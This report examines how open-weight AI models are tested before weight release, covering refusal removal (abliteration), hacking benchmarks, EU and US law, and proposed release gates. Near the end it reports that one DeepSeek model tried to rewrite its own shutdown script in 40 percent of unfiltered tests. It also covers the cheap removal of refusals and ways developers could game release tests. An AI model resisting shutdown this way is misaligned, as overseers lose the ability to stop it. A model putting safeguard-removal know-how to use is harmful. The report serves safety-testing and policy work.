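CAISI calls these safeguard results "a lower bound" on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it used only prompts to try to get past the refusals. It mentions abliteration as another way but did not test a version with the model-level safeguards removed. It could have made one, since it had downloaded the weights and was running them on its own servers. Cost is unlikely to have been the obstacle, as Vonk estimated the computing cost of abliterating GLM-5.3, which shares the same base model, at about $4,400.

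This omission matters more for some subjects than others. It may matter little for hacking, because a model that already attempts every attack-building task has few refusals left to remove. Its measured ability is therefore probably close to what an attacker would get.

In biology, refusals blocked some answers, and CAISI graded the rest for compliance and detail but not accuracy. Readers of the report therefore can't tell how much correct help the model would give if its refusals were removed, or calculate its safety gap.

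The same problem affects the comparison with closed models. CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards for the ability tests, but left the trained refusals in every model. If a model lost points because it refused, its score understates its ability by an unknown amount.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes tested it in between, but ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot was hosting it.

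Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models reached it in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

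The model completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network had no active defenders, so a real network would probably be harder to attack. The institutes conclude that the model could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it a way in.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so the institutes had little need to remove its refusals before measuring its hacking ability. They didn't assess its knowledge of biology, where refusals might have mattered more.

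This assessment shows that an official test before publication is feasible. It took no more than a week, and it was possible because Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service before releasing the weights. A test of tampering would have required more than hosted access, because outsiders can't abliterate a model without its weights. The developer would have to share the weights with the testers in advance or run the modifications itself.

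*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took the Kimi K3 results as a sign that open-weight models might be less dangerous than feared. That reassurance didn't last long, because GLM-5.3, announced three weeks after the assessment, scored 54.4 percent when Z.ai ran the same test. Neither the American nor the British institute has the legal power to block a release, so even a much more worrying result for Kimi K3 would have been only a warning.

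### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, which includes trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

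A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code comes closer than the Act to requiring a test of tampering. Signatories agree to use safeguards that can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they plan to release the model, and to run tests that reflect what realistic attackers could get out of it. They also agree to go ahead with a release only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, by a standard they set themselves. OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

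The threshold leaves out some models that matter. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been:

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below 10²⁵, and real training runs operate well below full speed. The Act would therefore not have presumed that gpt-oss-120b posed a systemic risk, although the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing one. OpenAI's worst-case test probably went beyond anything the Act would have required.

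Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. That would be about 700,000 GPU hours for gpt-oss-120b, whereas the abliteration of GLM-5.3, a model six times the size, took about 2,200. Someone who removes a model's refusals and shares the result will therefore almost never reach the threshold, although other laws may still apply to what people do with the copy.

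Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall can't remove copies people have already downloaded. The Act doesn't require approval before release, so the Commission may not examine a model until it is too late to contain it.

#### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Under the Act, letting others modify or copy a model counts as deploying it, so publishing weights is covered. Developers must publish a report about a new model no later than the day they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report and describe how far outside evaluators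 were involved.

The law doesn't specify a test with the refusals removed, and it sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model. A company can face penalties for failing to report or for breaking its own published safety policy. The revenue threshold for the stricter duties also excludes some developers of powerful open-weight models. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so the company was well below the threshold in 2026, regardless of GLM-5.3's capabilities.

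New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety policies and incident reports. As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring a test before weights are published, though bills to regulate the most capable models were pending.

### Who can stop a release

The table compares the tests and legal duties by whether they can affect publication.

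| Who tests | When | Refusals | Can the result stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Before the weights | Removed, with extra training in biology and hacking | Yes, if OpenAI decides so |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | Before the weights | Removed | Yes, if the company decides so |
| Z.ai and its security partners, GLM-5.3 | During the two weeks before the weights | No published result with refusals removed | Yes, if Z.ai decides so |
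| UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3 | 4 days before the weights were due | Intact | No, the institutes can only warn |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 31 days after the weights | Intact | No, the weights were already public |
| Anthropic, GLM-5.3 | About a month after the weights | Both intact and removed | No, the weights were already public |
| Developers under the EU AI Act and its code | Before release and afterwards | The Act doesn't specify; the code asks for resistance to fine-tuning attacks | Only if the developer judges the risk unacceptable; the Commission can step in later |
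| Developers under California's law | Report due by the day of release | Not specified | No, unless the developer's own policy forbids release |

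## Which measurements should decide whether weights are released?

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that makes publication depend on a test result. A developer could require a minimum cost for removing the safeguards. It could also set a maximum for the safety gap, for dangerous capability after removal, or for the risk the model adds beyond that of models people can already download. A limit on dangerous capability after removal is the best basis, because it applies to the model attackers will end up with. Each of the other measures can mislead a developer who relies on it alone.

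Developers have no common standard for deciding whether to release weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that the decision rests solely on their own judgement. The tests that such a standard would need are also rare. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their criteria for evaluating such models, and most met none. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded models of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned filtering training data, only that for gpt-oss reported tampering tests, and none mentioned a staged release. Some developers may have run tests without reporting them.

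### One model, four verdicts

Suppose an invented model complies with 3 percent of dangerous requests before removal and 95 percent afterwards. Testers spent $800 on removing its refusals. It answers 60 percent of questions about hazardous subjects correctly, with or without its refusals, and the best open-weight model already available answers 58 percent. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives the safety gap:

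before removal: 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.018

after removal: 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570

safety gap: 0.570 − 0.018 = 0.552

The limits in the table are invented too.

| Gate | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal cost | At least $100,000 | $800 | Fails |
| Safety gap | At most 0.10 | 0.552 | Fails |
| Dangerous capability after removal | Accuracy of at most 0.70 | 0.60 | Passes |
| Added risk | At most 0.05 above the best open-weight model | 0.02 | Passes |

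The gates give different results because the first two measure the refusals and the last two measure what the model can do without them. The refusals block nearly all of the model's dangerous help, but anyone with $800 and the right skills can remove them. Even then, the attacker gets a model barely better than one that was already free to download. If 0.70 is a sensible limit, publishing the weights adds little to what attackers can already do, however weak the refusals are.

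Suppose a second model's refusals cost $150,000 to remove, and it then answers 85 percent of the hazardous questions. It passes the cost gate but fails both capability gates. A developer who looked only at cost would publish the second model and hold back the first, although the second is much more dangerous once a single well-funded group has removed its refusals and shared the modified copy.

The $800 figure is still useful because it gives the first developer reason not to count refusals as protection against a determined attacker. Refusals may still protect ordinary users, for instance from advice on self-harm, but a test of hazardous knowledge doesn't measure that protection.

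### A minimum removal cost

The case for a cost gate is that many people could afford $800 to misuse a model, but far fewer could afford $100,000. The gate would also reward developers for building stronger safeguards, which a test that starts by removing the refusals does not.

If testers remove a model's safeguards cheaply even once, that is enough to fail it, but passing a model takes much more evidence. By the earlier calculation for failed attempts, testers would have to spend about $300,000 without success to support the claim that removal costs at least $100,000, and the result would cover only the approach they tried.

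None of the guidance discussed here sets a minimum cost for removing a model's safeguards. The closest is the EU code's request for safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers can yet make models resistant enough to matter. They write that even if a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost "tens of dollars".

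A developer could game the release test by hiring weak testers, excluding a method that works, or inflating the estimated cost of removing the safeguards, which depends heavily on the expenses testers count. Casper and colleagues also warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that happen to do well. A developer can reduce these problems by fixing the accounting rules in advance and rewarding outside teams that remove the safeguards for less than the cost limit.

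Even an accurate estimate of the effort needed to remove a model's safeguards applies only to the first person who removes them, because everyone else can download the modified model. Supporters of basing release decisions on this estimate can reply that a delay is still useful, since defenders can repair software before anyone removes the safeguards. That is a reasonable argument for making the estimate, but it depends on forecasting how long the delay will last, and nobody has shown that audits can do this.

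### A maximum safety gap

A large safety gap is a warning that tests of the released version reveal little about the danger. It also shows that the developer relies mostly on refusals for protection. A limit on the gap could push developers to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model instead. To apply the limit, testers would need to measure the model's accuracy and compliance before and after removing its safeguards. None of the guidance discussed here bases a release rule on the gap.

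A limit of 0.10 on the gap would be a poor rule because it could block the release of a model that could only guess at the answers. If removing the safeguards raised compliance from 3 to 95 percent, a model that got 25 percent of the questions right by guessing would have a gap of 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.23, more than twice the limit.

The developer of the first invented model could pass by making its refusals worse. If the model complied with 79 percent of dangerous requests from the start, the gap would be 0.60 × (0.95 − 0.79) = 0.096. This would give other users fewer protections without changing the model that attackers end up with.

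The developer could close this loophole by also requiring low compliance before removal. But the gap would then nearly equal the usable dangerous capability after removal, so it would be simpler to limit that capability directly.

### A maximum dangerous capability after removal

This gate starts from the assumption that someone will remove the refusals, and limits what that person could then do. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both tested models this way before publishing them. Casper and colleagues consider tampering tests necessary for assessing the real risks of open-weight models. They also want testers to try merging, pruning (deleting parts of the network) and distillation (training another model to imitate the first), as well as fine-tuning.

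To pass, a model must undergo a worst-case capability test in which testers try hard to make it more dangerous. The first hypothetical model would fail if extra training raised its accuracy by more than ten points. The developer could therefore cheat by training the altered copy badly, giving it poor tools or choosing questions it is known to get wrong. Outside testers can guard against this by choosing some of the tasks themselves and keeping them secret until the test.

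The limit is hard to set because a score of 0.70 on an exam doesn't correspond to any known amount of harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance, explains why. Serious harm usually requires a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Controls on physical materials may matter more than the model does. Inexpensive tests can also suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm.

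*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes testing for particular abilities that experts think would remove a bottleneck for someone trying to cause severe harm. A limit on such an ability would be easier to defend than one on a general exam score.

Estimates of expected harm are better suited to arguing about where a capability limit should be than to serving as the limit. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that publishing the weights of AI systems that could significantly help amateurs cause harm would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. It also argues that open-weight models could reduce the even larger risk of an AI takeover by speeding up safety research and making people more aware of AI. No audit can measure either effect. In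 its comments on the first US draft, the research organisation GovAI objected to letting a comparison of risk estimates determine whether to deploy a model.

A numerical threshold still has an advantage over a verbal one, because a developer can't quietly reinterpret it after seeing the result. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

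The best objection to an absolute limit is that it can block a model no more dangerous than one people already have. This would deny the public the new model's benefits without reducing what attackers can do.

### A maximum added risk

That objection is the reason for the fourth gate. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy paper, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. A later comment on the blog AI Snake Oil clarified that "marginal" means "compared with the alternatives", not that the risk is small.

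This approach has the most support. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft covers only the additional or novel risk of misuse that a model introduces, and NIST, the institute's parent body, stressed this point when it announced the revised version. Thinking Machines used the approach for Inkling. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy from the evaluation group METR, applies the same idea to theft by waiving some protections for unreleased weights if the model is weaker than an open-weight model already on the market.

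To apply the gate fairly, testers must remove refusals from both the old and new models and give both the same training and tools. They also need a large test. Even with 4,000 questions, the difference between scores of 0.60 and 0.58 has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the hypothetical model may be no better than the model it is compared with.

Models with equal scores can still pose different risks. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, how easily it can be customised, or its accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. A model that is no more capable than its rivals but runs on a laptop could give many more people access to the same knowledge.

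#### DeepSeek's version

The most detailed rule of this kind comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which published a summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, it rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. There are three levels:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish them after the standard assessment.
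- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. They need further analysis, safeguards, a test without guardrails and approval from an ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek will publish their weights only if its analysis shows a documented safety margin.

The first hypothetical model, which scores 0.60 against 0.58, would be at L2 if the leading closed models scored higher. It would therefore face much closer scrutiny under this policy than under a gate that allowed any increase up to 0.05.

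刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes DeepSeek's test without guardrails as one run without the safeguards on the company's servers. Turning those off leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and 刘 mentions no test with the refusals removed as well. If DeepSeek doesn't run such a test, it could place a model too low because the model refused some of the questions.

If release depends on how much risk a model adds beyond existing models, a developer could game the test by comparing its model with an old or badly tested rival. It could also publish a slightly weaker model first and use that as the baseline for the next one, so the baseline should exclude the developer's own recent models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash while it was holding back GLM-5.3, though there is no sign that it did so for this reason.

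#### How small steps add up

Suppose every release may score up to 0.05 more than the best open-weight model at the time. Starting from 0.58, three releases could reach:

0.58 → 0.63 → 0.68 → 0.73

Each model passes, and every developer can truthfully claim to have added little, yet the third model exceeds the absolute limit of 0.70. OpenAI's researchers warned of this problem when they tested gpt-oss.

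DeepSeek's policy requires a record of both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, according to 程, but doesn't specify how much weight the cumulative contribution should carry. A fixed limit on capability is more reliable because it doesn't rise with each release. Developers could also choose the baseline more carefully. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, the baseline is a model that someone had already judged safe enough to release. Under that rule, developers couldn't justify a release by comparing their model with one that had been published carelessly.

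Supporters of the added-risk gate can reply that once a dangerous model is public, withholding a similar one protects nobody. This is mostly right about attackers who can already run the first model, but less convincing if the second is cheaper to run. It also doesn't help decide whether to release the first model.

Actual increases between models can also be large. GLM-5.3 scored about 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on the ExploitBench hacking test, although different testers ran the two evaluations. Unless the change of testers explains most of the difference, a release rule that allowed an increase of at most five points would have blocked GLM-5.3.

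### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. Its researchers gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Some people argue that open-weight models add little because closed models can already do the same things, and these gaps indicate how long that takes to become true in hacking.

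The gap was wider in a long simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did not get as far as a weaker Claude model that was also seven months older. The institute combines both kinds of test in its overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, but considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

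The institute describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before comparable open-weight models appear. It warns that the estimate covers only hacking and doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026.

Publishing a model that is only as capable as an existing closed model can still add a lot of risk, because the controls a host places on a closed model don't come with published weights.

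### What the gates leave out

All four gates measure danger, not what people lose when a developer withholds a model. Thinking Machines notes that researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could study published weights. Users would also lose the privacy of running the model themselves and, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, a copy that the provider can't change or withdraw.

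Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run than closed ones. The institute estimates that one long run of its network attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help small companies compete, but they also help attackers.

In July 2026, when US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, Nvidia, Meta, Mozilla and others signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In the copy Microsoft published, they call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Google and OpenAI joined later but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

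Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But Amodei disputes that wider access automatically favours defenders, according to *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试* (李, 2026). He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Companies on both sides of the debate have a financial interest in its outcome.

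The evidence hasn't settled whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. TechFreedom (2024) quotes a US government report from that year, which found too little evidence on marginal risks and benefits to conclude that restrictions were warranted. Two years later, Thinking Machines still considered the balance between attackers and defenders uncertain.

The decision to release weights therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open-weight models by default and restrict them only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which openness depends on demonstrated safety.

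The two approaches would probably agree about the first invented model. They would disagree about one that scored 0.68 with a margin of error of 0.04, since its true score could be on either side of the limit. Because a developer can't recall weights once they are released, it makes sense to require the score plus its margin of error to be below the limit when the possible harm is mass death. For lesser harms, that would often be too strict.

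### Releasing in stages

Developers can widen access gradually instead of publishing the weights at once or never publishing them. Casper and colleagues recommend this so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and adjust their plans while they still can. Thinking Machines suggests starting with defenders, then letting vetted groups fine-tune a hosted copy, and giving the public monitored access before releasing the weights.

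Hosted fine-tuning is especially informative because the developer can watch how people customise the model. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using it as a trial stage would usually not want to block harmful training data, since the purpose is to observe realistic misuse. A trial that reveals little misuse doesn't prove the model is safe, though, because serious attackers know they are being watched and can wait for the weights.

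The more technical compromises are less developed. A developer can keep part of the model on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the withheld part if it is small. Encryption can let people use a model without seeing its weights, but Casper and colleagues report that it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

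Each stage needs its own criteria, but Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

### Which proposals contain a number

Most of these proposals name something to measure without giving a limit. The only large number is an estimate of harm.

| Proposal | What it compares or measures | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
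| Casper and colleagues | Effects of tampering, with staged release | None |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Added risk of misuse | None fixed in its objectives; developers judge what is proportionate |
| Frontier Model Forum | Scores against a model already judged safe | None; the new model scores "consistently lower" |
| Thinking Machines | Added risk over existing open-weight models | None; no "material" increase |
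| DeepSeek, as told by 程 | Risk against the best open and closed models | None; levels depend on rivals, and L3 requires a safety margin |
| *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* | Expected deaths | About 100,000 a year, as an estimate and not a limit |

Rules based on rivals' scores are easier to write than absolute limits, because nobody has to decide how much danger is acceptable. But they let the most permissive developer set the standard for everyone else.

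### Who should run the test

The developer is in the best position to test early because it has the weights, and often a version from before the refusal training, but it also has the strongest reason to want the model to pass. DeepSeek's policy separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). The ethics committee has at least seven members, all employees from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and can invite outside experts.

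DeepSeek has also used an outside tester, Concordia AI, which found that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them. People who download the weights get the model without the filters, so the 40 percent figure is the relevant one for a release.

Outside testers need more than ordinary customer access. Thinking Machines brought in four organisations to test Inkling, but it made and tested the versions without refusals itself. It would be better if the developer prepared such a version and an outside team, with its own budget, tried to make it more dangerous on secure machines. The developer should give that team its limits before the test begins. Government bodies could handle the most sensitive questions about weapons since, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes, they can work in classified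 settings.

Current practice falls short of this. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers use legal terms or technical barriers that obstruct good-faith safety testing. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House set up voluntary government testing before release for the most capable closed American models, but exempted American open-weight ones. Testing before release matters most for the exempted models.

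### What to publish

Developers can let the public check a release decision without giving attackers instructions. They can publish:

- the limits, and the date they set them
- a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, which would no longer match if anyone changed the file
- the types of removal the testers tried, the number of attempts and the full cost, including labour
- compliance and ability before and after removal, with margins of error
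- the models used for comparison, and how the testers treated them

Developers should withhold the training examples, exact settings, successful prompts, dangerous answers and modified weights. Casper and colleagues want more openness about methods and evaluations, because outsiders can't build on tests they can't examine. Withholding these details does cause that problem, but developers can reduce it by giving vetted researchers the full record.

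Publishing a low estimate of the cost of removing safeguards does little harm, because attackers can already see from thousands of modified models that removal is easy. A claim that removal costs more than $100,000 is more likely to attract people who want to disprove it. Their attempts would be useful while the developer still holds the weights but dangerous after release, so the developer should invite them beforehand.

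DeepSeek will use each model card to list the risks it assessed, summarize the results and explain why it published the model. It hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models, so outsiders may not learn how close a model came to the limit. Publishing the size of the margin would show them this without revealing how to misuse the model.

### When a result expires

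If an audit removes a model's refusals, that result remains valid, but a finding that they couldn't be removed can be out of date as soon as someone invents a new method.

Capability results apply only to one set of weights and the tools available at the time. Results about added risk also depend on what other developers publish, so they can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. With a lag of four to seven months, a six-month-old comparison may leave out a whole generation of open-weight models. A newer comparison will usually make the release look less risky, so a developer whose model fails can wait until its rivals catch up, which wouldn't help under an absolute limit.

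Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't reverse the release if a test result expires. It should therefore repeat the tests before release if it changes the weights, a new removal method appears or the release slips by more than about three months. The three-month limit is a judgement, chosen to be shorter than the lag. After publication, the developer can still use new results to warn users and to inform the decision about its next model, and hubs can use them to decide what to take down.

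The limit also needs a review date. Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today could become less risky as defences improve. If most vulnerable software has been repaired by the review date, the same hacking score may justify releasing the model.
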